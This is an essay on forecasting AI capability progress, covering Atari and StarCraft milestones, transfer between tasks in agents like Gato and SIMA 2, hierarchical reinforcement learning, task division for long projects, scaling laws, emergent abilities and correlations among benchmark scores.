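| Agent57 | 2020 | about 90 billion | 1,933% |
| Dreamer | 2023 | 200 million | 830% |

The best median score more than quadrupled between Ape-X and R2D2, then hardly changed over the next two years. Extending an exponential curve fitted to the 2016 to 2018 results would have greatly overestimated the 2020 score. Progress on the median may have slowed partly because some researchers had turned to the games that programs still failed.

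Brundage had expected some limit, because the rules cap the time allowed for each game. The games themselves also have limits. In Pong, a perfect score of 21 points is only 118% of the tester's level after rescaling, so no program could meet Brundage's 120% standard for "superhuman" play.

#### Montezuma's Revenge and the other hard games

A program can reach a high median score without solving two difficulties that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues describe. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before earning any points, so a program that explores at random gets almost nothing to learn from. In Skiing, each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the reward comes only at the end of the run, so the program has to work out which of its many earlier moves lost time.

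Programs passed Brundage's 120% mark on Montezuma's Revenge in 2018. That October, OpenAI's Random Network Distillation averaged about 8,000 points, roughly 170% of the tester's score, without any human demonstrations. Go-Explore, from early 2019, averaged over 43,000 points, about nine times the tester's score. It stores promising positions and returns to them to explore further. It could return by reloading a saved position directly, which an ordinary player cannot do. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues list it among methods that sidestep the exploration problem with specially designed features, knowledge of the game or privileged training.

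Their own program, Agent57, was the first to beat the human tester on all 57 games using the same settings for every game. It earns an internal reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which gives it something to learn from when the game awards no points. It also learns 32 ways of playing, which range from very exploratory to purely score-seeking and give different weight to distant rewards. A controller tries them out and uses the ones that work best in each game. Agent57 beat the tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion to do so on Skiing, the last game.

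In the same comparison, MuZero had a higher median than Agent57 but beat the tester on only 51 games, and in Venture it did no better than random play. The best median had already passed 100% in 2015, but it took nearly five more years for one program to reach that level on every game. Nobody could have predicted that delay from the chart of medians, because a median doesn't show how a program does on its worst games. A forecaster interested in the hardest games would have had to plot them separately, and Montezuma's Revenge had no trend to extend because program after program scored zero on it.

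Beating the tester is also a higher standard in some games than in others. In Skiing the tester was close to perfect, about 92% of the way from random play to the best possible result. In most other games the standard was much lower. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports that the tester averaged only 13% of the human record. Dreamer, the paper's program, had a median of 830% against the tester but averaged 38% of the record, with scores above the record counted as 100%.

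#### StarCraft

Brundage had also given a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. StarCraft is a war game in which players act simultaneously and see only part of the map. He thought a mix of deep learning, hierarchical methods, more hardware and more researchers might be enough to win, but that larger breakthroughs might be needed.

In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, by five games to none each. DeepMind announced the results the following month. On a plain reading, the event happened days before the forecast's deadline, though the forecast had not specified the conditions of a match. His Brier score is the same either way, since a 50% forecast adds 0.25 whether or not the event happens, but the result suggests that his optimism about StarCraft was better founded than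 the failed tournament forecast implied.

### Did programs learn faster?

Besides final scores, Brundage forecast data efficiency. He predicted that a program would match A3C's Atari score with 5% of the data, which he described as twice UNREAL's efficiency. He relied on UNREAL's roughly tenfold gain in learning speed over A3C, but Jaderberg and colleagues had measured that gain on Labyrinth, not Atari.

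Grading the forecast was difficult because papers rarely reported how much data a program had used at each stage of training. Brundage looked at Rainbow's learning curve and saw it pass A3C's final level by about 10 million frames, 5% of Rainbow's own 200 million. But the forecast referred to 5% of A3C's data, and A3C's designers had apparently never published that total. Bellemare first assumed that A3C had used 320 million frames, which would have put Rainbow at 7% or 8% and made the forecast false. After comparing several papers, he estimated about a billion frames for A3C and agreed that the forecast was true.

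Learning speed kept improving after that. Hessel and colleagues had already found that Rainbow needed 7 million frames to match DQN's best performance. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presented MEME, a program based on Agent57 that outscored the human tester on all 57 games with about a two-hundredth of the data Agent57 needed. The gain varied by game. In Asterix, MEME scored about 862,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had reached 763,000 after 90 billion. In Alien, MEME had about 84,000 points after a billion frames, a third of Agent57's final score.

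### How the researchers' survey compared

A 2016 survey asked machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. According to Grace, the median forecast was a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. Agent57 appeared in March 2020, but the survey asked when the task would become *feasible*, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, and that may have happened even earlier.

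Grace thought it more likely than not that Agent57 had met the survey's milestone. The milestone covered "all Atari games", and the console has hundreds, but most of the 57 tested were chosen at random, so a similar program could probably learn the rest. She was less sure how good the human testers were, since people have posted much higher scores online.

The researchers were probably too cautious, but the evidence is weak because only 19 people answered one version of the question and 20 the other, and events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Brundage was too optimistic about the hardest part of the same task. He gave a 70% chance of superhuman play in Montezuma's Revenge by the end of 2017, but programs did not reliably reach that level until 2018, and none could also beat the tester on the other 56 games until 2020.

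## Do skills learned separately combine into broader ones?

Agent57 succeeded on all 57 Atari games, but a separate copy was trained for each game, so the copy that had mastered Skiing could not play Pong. Such results show that a training method is widely useful, but not that learning one skill makes a system better at another, which is what people usually have in mind when they treat narrow gains as progress towards general ability.

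Researchers have tried two ways of building broader abilities from separate skills. In *multitask learning*, they train one system on many tasks together, hoping that practice on one task will help with the others. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a higher level of the program chooses subgoals and a lower level carries them out, so the program can combine short skills into longer ones.

### One method or one system?

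"One AI masters many tasks" can mean that the tasks share a training method, as with Agent57, or that they share a trained network. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) points out that sharing a training method is much more common. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dreamer learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, but with new weights (the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned) for each one.

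When tasks share weights, learning one can help another (*positive transfer*) or harm it. Researchers measure transfer by taking a network trained on other tasks and a network with random weights, then training both equally on a new task. Transfer is negative if the previously trained network does worse. *Interference* is the harm that tasks do to each other when a network learns them together. Researchers look for it by comparing the shared network with one of the same size trained on a single task. They measure *forgetting* by testing a skill, training the network on something else, and testing the skill again.

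Interference is the hardest of these to measure fairly. A specialist network spends all its training on one task, so it may outperform a shared network because it trained more on that task rather than because the shared network's tasks interfered with each other.

### Gato and the first generalist agents

DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was the best-known early attempt to train a single network on many kinds of task. Reed and colleagues converted text, images, button presses and robot joint movements into one kind of sequence and trained a network of about 1.2 billion weights to predict what comes next. For games and robots, the sequences were recordings of specialist programs that had already done the exploring, so Gato learned these tasks by imitation.

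On more than 450 of 604 control tasks, Gato got over halfway from random play to the score of the specialist it imitated. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. The same network design at the same size, trained on Atari alone, did so on 44 of 51 games, and in the other seven the specialists it imitated were below human level. The general version therefore reached human level on only about half as many games. Reed and colleagues thought a larger network might close this gap. They had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and in their tests bigger versions did better after the same amount of training. But Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training data, so some of the gap may come from less training on Atari.

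They also kept four tasks out of the training data, then gave a smaller version of Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each. The results were mixed:

- In swinging up a pole on a cart, prior training on everything helped most, and prior training on text and images alone made no difference.
- In a simulated robot assembly task, training on everything again helped most, but text and images alone left the network worse off than no prior training.
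- In a 3D foraging game, prior training on similar 3D games was already enough to come close to the maximum score. Text and images helped too, perhaps because the game's pictures look fairly natural.
- In Atari boxing, a network with random weights seemed to do better than any of the trained ones, including one that had learned only from other Atari games.

Transfer was much stronger between closely related tasks. Reed and colleagues had already trained Gato on data from robots stacking red blocks on blue ones. They then trained it on 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, along with some simulated examples. Gato succeeded at the new task 60% of the time on a real robot, while a program that learned the task from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts.

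Miles Brundage forecast a breakthrough in transfer learning that did not happen. Five years after his forecast, one of the most ambitious multitask systems built by then did no better on a new Atari game for having played dozens of others.

*RoboCat* (2023) describes a successor to Gato that covered 253 robot tasks and added new ones in rounds. It learned each new task using 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations, then practised it to generate more data for the next round of training.

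A network that learns tasks one after another severely forgets the earlier ones, though retraining on old and new data together can get around this. *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, by the game programmer John Carmack (2025), describes a program that learns a game, spends millions of steps on others and then returns to the first. It plays almost randomly at the start, but relearns the game faster than it originally learned it. Every adjustment for a new game also changes, at least slightly, the weights that the old game relied on, and the damage adds up over billions of steps. People, by contrast, keep much of a skill for years without practice. Carmack also complains that a program that has spent weeks mastering dozens of games still approaches the next one "like an idiot".

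### What changed by 2026

Most of the newer agents start from a large pretrained model, which affects many skills at once. SIMA 2 starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model. It sees only the screen and plays commercial 3D games by keyboard and mouse, following instructions such as "gather wood". In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained it mainly on recordings of human players and then by trial and error. In the games it had trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players.

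SIMA 2's results on unfamiliar games are better evidence of transfer. The team tested both agents on 50 kinds of task in Minecraft, which neither had trained on. SIMA 1 completed only two kinds, while SIMA 2 completed 26 at least some of the time. People with gaming experience who were new to Minecraft also struggled, succeeding on 19% of a sample of the tasks on their first attempts, though the team warns against close comparison because people and agents failed in different ways.

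SIMA 2 combined Gemini's knowledge of things like campfires and zombies with motor skills learned from other games. Each was of little use alone for playing new games. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. SIMA 1 had trained on plenty of gameplay but wasn't built on a language model, and it played new games badly. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, since SIMA 2's training was also improved in other ways.

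SIMA 2 also lost some of Gemini's knowledge, even though the team had mixed non-game data into its training to prevent this. After the full training, it scored 8% lower than the original model in coding, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower in science, in relative terms. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression. That seems to understate the drop in science, but the agent clearly kept most of its general knowledge.

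Other projects have also found transfer, mostly over short distances:

- *NitroGen* (2026) presents a model that learned to copy players' actions from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, it succeeded up to 52% more often than models trained from scratch. That is a relative gain and the best case; it would raise a success rate of 40% to about 61%.
- *Odysseus* (2026) reports on a language model with vision that practised five levels of *Super Mario Land*. It showed signs of improvement on five other levels and on the 32 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, a different game in the same series.
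- In a project that Luo and colleagues cite, a model trained on 307 hours of play in adapted web games raised its progress on a separate set of games from 30.0% to 53.1%.

The most informative of these experiments tested 120 combinations of training data quantity, game-world variety and model size. More variety helped in related worlds but much less in distant ones. Early in training, the model learned to use the controls, which helped in almost every world. Later it learned about particular worlds, and the gains were limited to those worlds and similar ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that, with shared weights, skill with an interface transfers more widely than knowledge of a world.

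An experiment with browser games also shows that transfer can fail on harder tasks. A small model trained on two or three games completed the easier task in 26 of 30 runs in one unseen game and 24 of 30 in another. It failed every run on the harder task, as did every other method tested.

Agents now normally gain something from games they learned earlier, which was less common in 2022. A forecaster can reasonably treat progress on one game as evidence about similar games with similar controls, and as weaker evidence about games with different rules. None of these experiments shows that the gains from many games add up to skill at everything. Tests built entirely from unfamiliar problems are a more direct way to check whether they do.

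### Why subgoals shorten a search

Hierarchical reinforcement learning deals with a different obstacle, the long wait for a first reward that defeated so many programs on Montezuma's Revenge.

The standard formal unit is the *option*, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define by three parts:

- an *initiation set* I, the situations in which the option may start;
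- a *policy* π, which gives the probability of each action in each situation;
- a *termination condition* β, the probability that the option stops when it reaches a given situation.

An option for opening a door, for example, can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so a higher-level policy can choose between "open the door" and "step left" in the same way.

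Subgoals can greatly reduce the number of attempts a program needs to learn a long task. In an invented game, a program has four possible moves at each step. Ten correct moves lead to a key, and ten more lead from the key to a locked door. Any wrong move ends the attempt, and only reaching the door earns points. A program moving at random gets all 20 moves right about once in 4²⁰ attempts, or 1.1 trillion. If the program also rewards itself for reaching the key, it finds the key after about 4¹⁰ attempts, or one million, and learns that route. It then needs about another million attempts to find the way to the door, so the attempts for the two searches are added rather than multiplied.

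If a route has L moves with b choices each and the program divides it into k equal stages, the expected number of attempts is k × b^(L/k).

| Stages | Moves in each stage | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (door only) | 20 | 1.1 trillion |
| 2 (key, then door) | 10 | 2.1 million |
| 4 | 5 | 4,096 |

The example assumes that the player can repeat a stage perfectly after succeeding once, and that the subgoals lie on the right route. A subgoal ten moves down a dead end would take a million attempts to reach and bring the player no closer to the door. Most of the reduction in attempts comes from the extra reward, which a program could give itself without any hierarchy. Options themselves let the higher level make two decisions instead of twenty, and let the program reuse "get the key" in another room.

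*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar test on a row of six positions. The player starts next to the exit at the left end. Leaving earns 0.01 points, or 1 point if the player has first visited the right end. Attempts to move right fail half the time and send the player left instead. Even a perfect player reaches the right end only one time in five, so the best possible average is about 0.21. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, ended up earning only 0.01. A two-level program that treated every position as a possible subgoal averaged about 0.13.

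### Hierarchy on Montezuma's Revenge

The first room of Montezuma's Revenge is a larger version of the key-and-door game. The player has to use three ladders to reach a key worth 100 points, then get to a door worth 300. DQN never found either reward, according to *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

Kulkarni and colleagues gave their program a higher-level *meta-controller* that chose a goal, such as a ladder or the key, and a lower-level *controller* that chose the joystick actions. The controller received an internal reward whenever it reached the goal, while the meta-controller learned from the game's own points. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) puts the average score at around 400, which matches the value of the key and the door. This was up from zero, but only about 8% of the human tester's score.

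People had chosen those goals by hand, which is a serious limitation if the aim is general ability. The planning program in *SDRL* (2018) also relied on six predefined locations. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a two-level program learned its own subgoals, at roughly the same ladder and key that Kulkarni and colleagues had picked. It started learning much earlier than a network with memory but no hierarchy. That network took more than 300 rounds of training to reach 400 points and stayed there until about round 900.

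Finding good subgoals turned out to be the difficult part. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving the task without one. The extra work is worthwhile only if the program can reuse its options on enough later tasks. The levels also interfere with each other's learning, because the higher level chooses among skills that keep changing. If the program can interrupt its options freely, it can learn to stop every option after one step, which eliminates the hierarchy.

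### How did long-task ability arrive?

The programs that went far beyond the first room mostly used other methods. Random Network Distillation and Agent57 relied on *exploration bonuses*, internal rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. These bonuses serve the same purpose as subgoals, but nobody has to decide where the subgoals are. Other programs learned from recordings of expert players.

The division is only approximate. The saved positions in Go-Explore worked somewhat like subgoals. Agent57's controller was a kind of higher level, but it chose a style of play rather than a place to go.

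Brundage had thought hierarchical methods might help in StarCraft, which is also a mixed case. Luo and colleagues credit the success of the winning program, AlphaStar, mainly to large-scale training and competition between copies of the program, but Klissarov and colleagues cite it as an example of how structure supplied by experts can make learning easier.

The larger change came from language models. A program that has to open a locked door no longer needs to discover that keys matter, because a language model was trained on text about keys and doors and can write "find the key" as the next step. Klissarov and colleagues report that skills in agents built on these models are now most often defined by descriptions in ordinary language. They treat such agents as a form of hierarchical reinforcement learning because they too have a goal, a policy for reaching it and a point at which to stop.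 But the information about which subgoals are useful comes from text that people wrote.

Luo and colleagues describe two results in which agents used written plans and stored skills to get far in complex games. In NetHack, a long, difficult dungeon game, researchers gave a language model a library of skills written as code. Without further training, the model progressed almost three times as far as it did with single actions, at 86% lower cost per game. In Minecraft, four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote 2,783 programs and defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, after about 27 hours in a random world. The researchers call this the first fully autonomous completion of the game. It was a single run on the Easy setting, and the agents acted through a software library that offers higher-level commands than a keyboard and mouse.

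The people who expected long tasks to need subgoals were largely right, but a forecaster who had tracked only the scores of hierarchical learning programs would have been following the wrong trend. Exploration bonuses and computing power solved the Atari problem, and pretrained language models later supplied most of the planning. This is a reason to forecast what systems will be able to do separately from how they will do it. The length of tasks that AI completes can keep growing after one method replaces another, and a forecast tied to the old method would miss that growth.

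### Is hierarchical planning still unsolved?

Some sceptics say that hierarchical planning is one of the basic problems researchers must solve before AGI, and that language models have made no progress on it. People easily break tasks into smaller ones, from planning a journey down to moving a foot, but no learning method reliably produces that ability from experience alone.

The last part has good support. Klissarov and colleagues find no generally reliable way for a program to discover its own options, and they say the instability between levels is still poorly understood. Carmack thinks programs are still orders of magnitude less efficient than people at games like Montezuma's Revenge, and he doubts that researchers are on the right track.

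The claim of no progress is much harder to defend in 2026. Finishing Minecraft takes a long chain of gathering, crafting, travel and fighting, and the agents planned it themselves. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives similar evidence from software in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was tested on 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. It solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. Cotra adds that agents had completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler.

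Combining slow planning with fast action remains a weakness. Luo and colleagues describe a test on four sets of games in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.1 points when the game paused to let it think, and 17.6 when the game kept running. A much smaller model trained on gameplay fell only from 33.9 to 29.5, so it outscored GPT-5.6 Sol when the game didn't pause. Designers often respond by building a hierarchy by hand. In one version of SIMA 2, the larger Gemini Pro watches the game and sends occasional instructions, while SIMA 2 handles the keyboard and mouse.

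These results are compatible if carrying out a nested plan and learning a good hierarchy from raw experience are treated as separate abilities. Current agents can often carry out a nested plan, especially when they have time to think and useful commands to call. Learning a good hierarchy from raw experience, as an animal might, is still an open problem. Carrying out plans matters more for forecasting what AI will do in offices, though learning hierarchies may matter more for robots or for work that nobody has described in writing.

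### Do very long projects consist of shorter tasks?

Cotra argues that if agents can plan, they may be able to handle projects of any length once they can manage surprisingly short tasks alone, because human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer.

A person who spends an hour fixing one bug can't usefully share the job, since each step depends on what they learned in the steps before it. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has separate parts, but they affect each other constantly. A month-long project divides fairly well, and people nearly always split projects that take years of work among a team. Cotra compares many large software projects to an arithmetic test with a hundred questions, which takes a long time but consists of tasks that each take 30 seconds or less. Some long projects may not divide this way, such as a mathematician's year-long struggle with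 one conjecture.

In the extreme version of the argument, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Some agents would divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and all would keep good enough records that none needed to keep track of the whole project. The broad ability to do long projects would then come from the narrower ability to do tasks of about two weeks. A forecaster who waited for AI to do a year-long task in one go would recognize that broad ability too late.

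Cotra thinks this "*probably* won't fully work". People on a project benefit from understanding the larger picture in ways written plans do not capture. She suggests that dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that understanding might itself be a two-month task. If so, agents with an 80-hour limit could do the pieces but not write the plan. Two months is about 330 working hours, roughly two doublings beyond 80. If time horizons keep doubling every 4.3 months, as in the exponential fit to METR's data, the need for a good plan would delay such projects by about nine months.

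The argument also depends heavily on the agent completing each piece consistently. Suppose a project has 50 pieces and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. With no checking, the whole project is right only 36% of the time. METR's usual time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, at which the chance of 50 successes in a row is practically zero. But if tests catch every failure, and each new attempt has the same 50% chance of success, the agent needs about two attempts per piece, or 100 in all. The argument is therefore most convincing for work that computers can check easily, as they can much software, and weaker where a mistake in one piece goes unnoticed until the end.

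Cotra still expects division of labour to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. AI agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they can write far more plans, notes and progress reports than a human team would tolerate. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large human team would need, rather than the time one person would need. A project that takes one person two years but a team one month would then count as a one-month task.

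## What changed when generative models improved many skills at once?

For decades, improving a machine translation program did little for programs that wrote code or answered questions. Forecasters had to chart each skill separately, and a rise in one was no reason to expect a rise in another. Large language models changed this. They are *generative models*, which learn to produce data such as text or images, and a better one usually scores higher in dozens of subjects at once.

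Some generative models improved only narrowly. Between 2014 and 2018, computer-generated faces went from small, blurry grey squares to sharp colour portraits, a trend anyone could have plotted. But a network trained only on photographs of faces could draw only faces. The trend was therefore weak evidence about when a machine would draw a street from a written description, and no evidence about progress in translation.

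### Why does predicting text teach other skills?

A language model works on text split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a passage, it gives a probability to every possible next token. In a stage called *pretraining*, the training software adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

To predict much of this text well, a model has to be able to do particular tasks. When a page has the same paragraph in English and then in German, a model that can translate will predict the German better than one that can't. Programmers often describe a piece of code in a comment above it, so predicting the code means writing a program that fits the description. Predicting the answer key to a chemistry or law exam means answering the questions. The model gets no separate training for each subject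 and uses one set of weights for all of them, so more computation or a better design tends to improve its performance in all of them.

People can then use these skills by writing the start of a document whose natural continuation is the answer they want. If a prompt contains three English sentences, each followed by its German translation, and then a fourth English sentence, the model will probably continue in German. This technique is called *few-shot prompting*, and the model's ability to pick up a task from such examples is called *in-context learning*. Developers later train the model on requests paired with good responses (*instruction tuning*) and use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where software can check the result. Developers choose the tasks in these later stages, so the gains may be less evenly spread than those from pretraining.

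Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes how models trained only to predict web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. New releases still bring gains on many tests. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 included a table of nineteen varied benchmarks on which the model held the record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists records by a single model in computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

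### The scaling law

Pretraining also gave forecasters an unusually regular trend. A model's error, or *loss*, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. As developers use more computation, the error falls roughly according to a scaling law:

error = floor + a × (computation)^(−b)

The floor is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model couldn't reliably predict the name a novelist will choose for a character. The constant a is the removable error at the starting point, and b determines how quickly that error shrinks.

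Suppose the floor is 1.7, a is 1 and b is 0.15, with computation counted in multiples of a first small training run. These numbers are invented, but the shape of the curve is typical. The table also gives the *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the error. It equals the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty.

| Computation | Error | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
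| 1 | 2.70 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 2.41 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.95 | 7.0 |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 29% of the removable error, so the absolute gains shrink from 0.29 to 0.10. According to Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, researchers have measured how scale affects perplexity over more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers can use such measurements to estimate a very large model's error from much smaller models, as long as the computation and data for the larger model exist.

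However, hardly anyone cares about perplexity for its own sake, and a smooth fall in average error doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in any particular skill. The average covers all text, and most skills matter for only a little of it. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, a model could go from hopeless to perfect at arithmetic, cutting its error on those tokens from 2 to 0, and its overall error would fall by only 0.0002, which is too little to notice on a chart of the loss.

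### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Arithmetic was one of the first puzzling cases. According to Google Research, OpenAI's GPT-3 models did hardly better than chance at adding multi-digit numbers, from the smallest, with 100 million weights, up to the one with 13 billion. Performance jumped beyond that size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks among other reported examples.

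Abilities that appear suddenly would be a serious problem for trend forecasting. A forecaster who saw five scores near zero would predict a sixth, and would be wrong just when a new ability arrived.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Language researchers often use *exact match*, which gives a point only for a completely correct answer. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, explains that an addition off by one digit then gets the same score as one that is wildly wrong, so gradual improvement in small models doesn't show. Schaeffer also scored a large vision model as harshly as language researchers score language models, and it seemed to have emergent abilities too, although nobody had reported them in such models before.

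#### A ten-step answer

A simple calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, so its chance of a completely correct answer is p¹⁰. Suppose also that the error on each step, measured as −ln(p), starts at 1.6 and halves with every tenfold increase in computation, which is a smooth scaling law.

| Computation | One step right | All ten steps right |
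|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 61% |

On a test of 100 such problems, the six models would typically solve 0, 0, 2, 14, 37 and 61. Someone who saw only the first three results might conclude that the models lacked the ability. Partial credit for each step would have shown steady progress from the start. A much longer test would have shown it too, since the second model would solve about three problems in 10,000.

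A forecaster who knows the number of steps can predict later scores. The negative logarithm of the ten-step score is ten times the step error, so it also falls as a power of computation, as in the formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to Apple's models. But a small mistake in forecasting the step error causes a proportionally larger mistake in forecasting the ten-step score. If the step error at 1,000 units of computation turned out to be 0.3 instead of 0.2, the model would get 74% of steps right instead of 82%, and 5% of whole answers right instead of 14%.

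#### Later evidence

All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their pretraining loss. They found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains even with continuous scoring. They therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

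Their definition suits forecasters better than one based on size, because loss is predictable. But the tipping point is hard to find before any model has reached it. In the invented scaling law above, a model needs about 3,000 units of computation to reach an error of 2.00 and about 10,000 to reach 1.95. If the tipping point were 1.95, a forecaster who placed it at 2.00 would underestimate the necessary computation by a factor of more than three.

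Experiments with repeated training runs also point to real jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the scores can fall into two groups, because some runs acquire the skill and others don't. The average over many runs can still rise gradually as a larger share of them succeed, but a company that trains one very expensive model sees only one result.

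Some jumps may occur because a model gets better at understanding the question. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites an argument that larger models get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt, and that instruction tuning helps them follow what the prompt asks. If so, a sudden gain in arithmetic might partly be a gain in recognising that the prompt calls for arithmetic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking for this by removing the examples. It also suggests using a continuous score, varying the prompts, separating easy questions from hard ones, and looking inside the model for signs of progress before the visible jump. A claim of emergence is much stronger if it survives all these checks than if it rests on a single chart.

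On average, benchmark scores follow loss closely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between 31 models' error per character of text and their scores on twelve benchmarks. Individual tasks can still behave irregularly, as many did when Lourie and colleagues re-examined them.

The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues therefore helps forecasters, but the jumps still matter. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a customer may have no use for nine correct steps out of ten. The finer score is better for predicting an ability, though the all-or-nothing score is often closer to what people will notice when it arrives.

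### Why ten rising benchmarks are not ten confirmations

If one training run improves many skills, scores on different benchmarks should rise and fall together across models. Epoch AI checked this using rank correlation, which is 1 if models rank in the same order on two benchmarks and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Among 15 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so a model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding too.

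These figures probably overstate how well one skill predicts another among current models. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. Epoch AI's data on METR's time horizons also span many years, from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Opus 4.5 would beat GPT-2 XL on almost any test, so data covering such a long period show high correlations even if the skills have nothing in common except that they all improved.

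Even so, the overlap is large enough to change how a forecaster should count evidence. Suppose ten trend forecasts have errors of the same size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.7. (That number is invented, because Epoch AI measured correlations between scores, not between forecast errors.) For n forecasts with error correlation ρ, the average is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

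independent forecasts. Here that is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.7), or about 1.4. With a hundred benchmarks the answer is still about 1.4. Someone who points to ten rising lines as ten separate confirmations of rapid progress is mostly counting one fact ten times. Brundage's three successful Atari forecasts had the same weakness, since all of them depended on Ape-X.

Shared causes also make extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten benchmarks an 80% chance of passing some mark next year. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them pass is 11%, and the chance that none does is one in ten million. If a single cause decides all ten, those chances are 80% and 20%. A slowdown in pretraining could break many trends in the same year, and a new training method could speed them all up. Error bars calculated as if the benchmarks were independent are therefore much too narrow.

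Results on some benchmarks also help predict results on others, which is useful when nobody has yet run a new model on the benchmark a forecaster cares about. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single capability number. It accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

### Is there one underlying ability?

Epoch AI distinguishes two possible explanations for the common factor in the scores, "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, the skills are separate and each takes its own work, but companies improve them all because customers want them and the companies can afford it. The benchmark charts would look much the same in both worlds, so the common factor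 alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

To look for differences beyond the common factor, Epoch AI used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then the next such sum, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at using computers and completing office tasks, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness".

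Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their one-number model. Claude models did better than predicted on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

This is some evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become equally exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI considers it weak evidence and gives more weight to the money companies spend on specialised training tasks for particular industries. That isn't decisive either, because practice on those tasks may also improve other skills. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for, but outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't easily tell which benchmarks are unusual.

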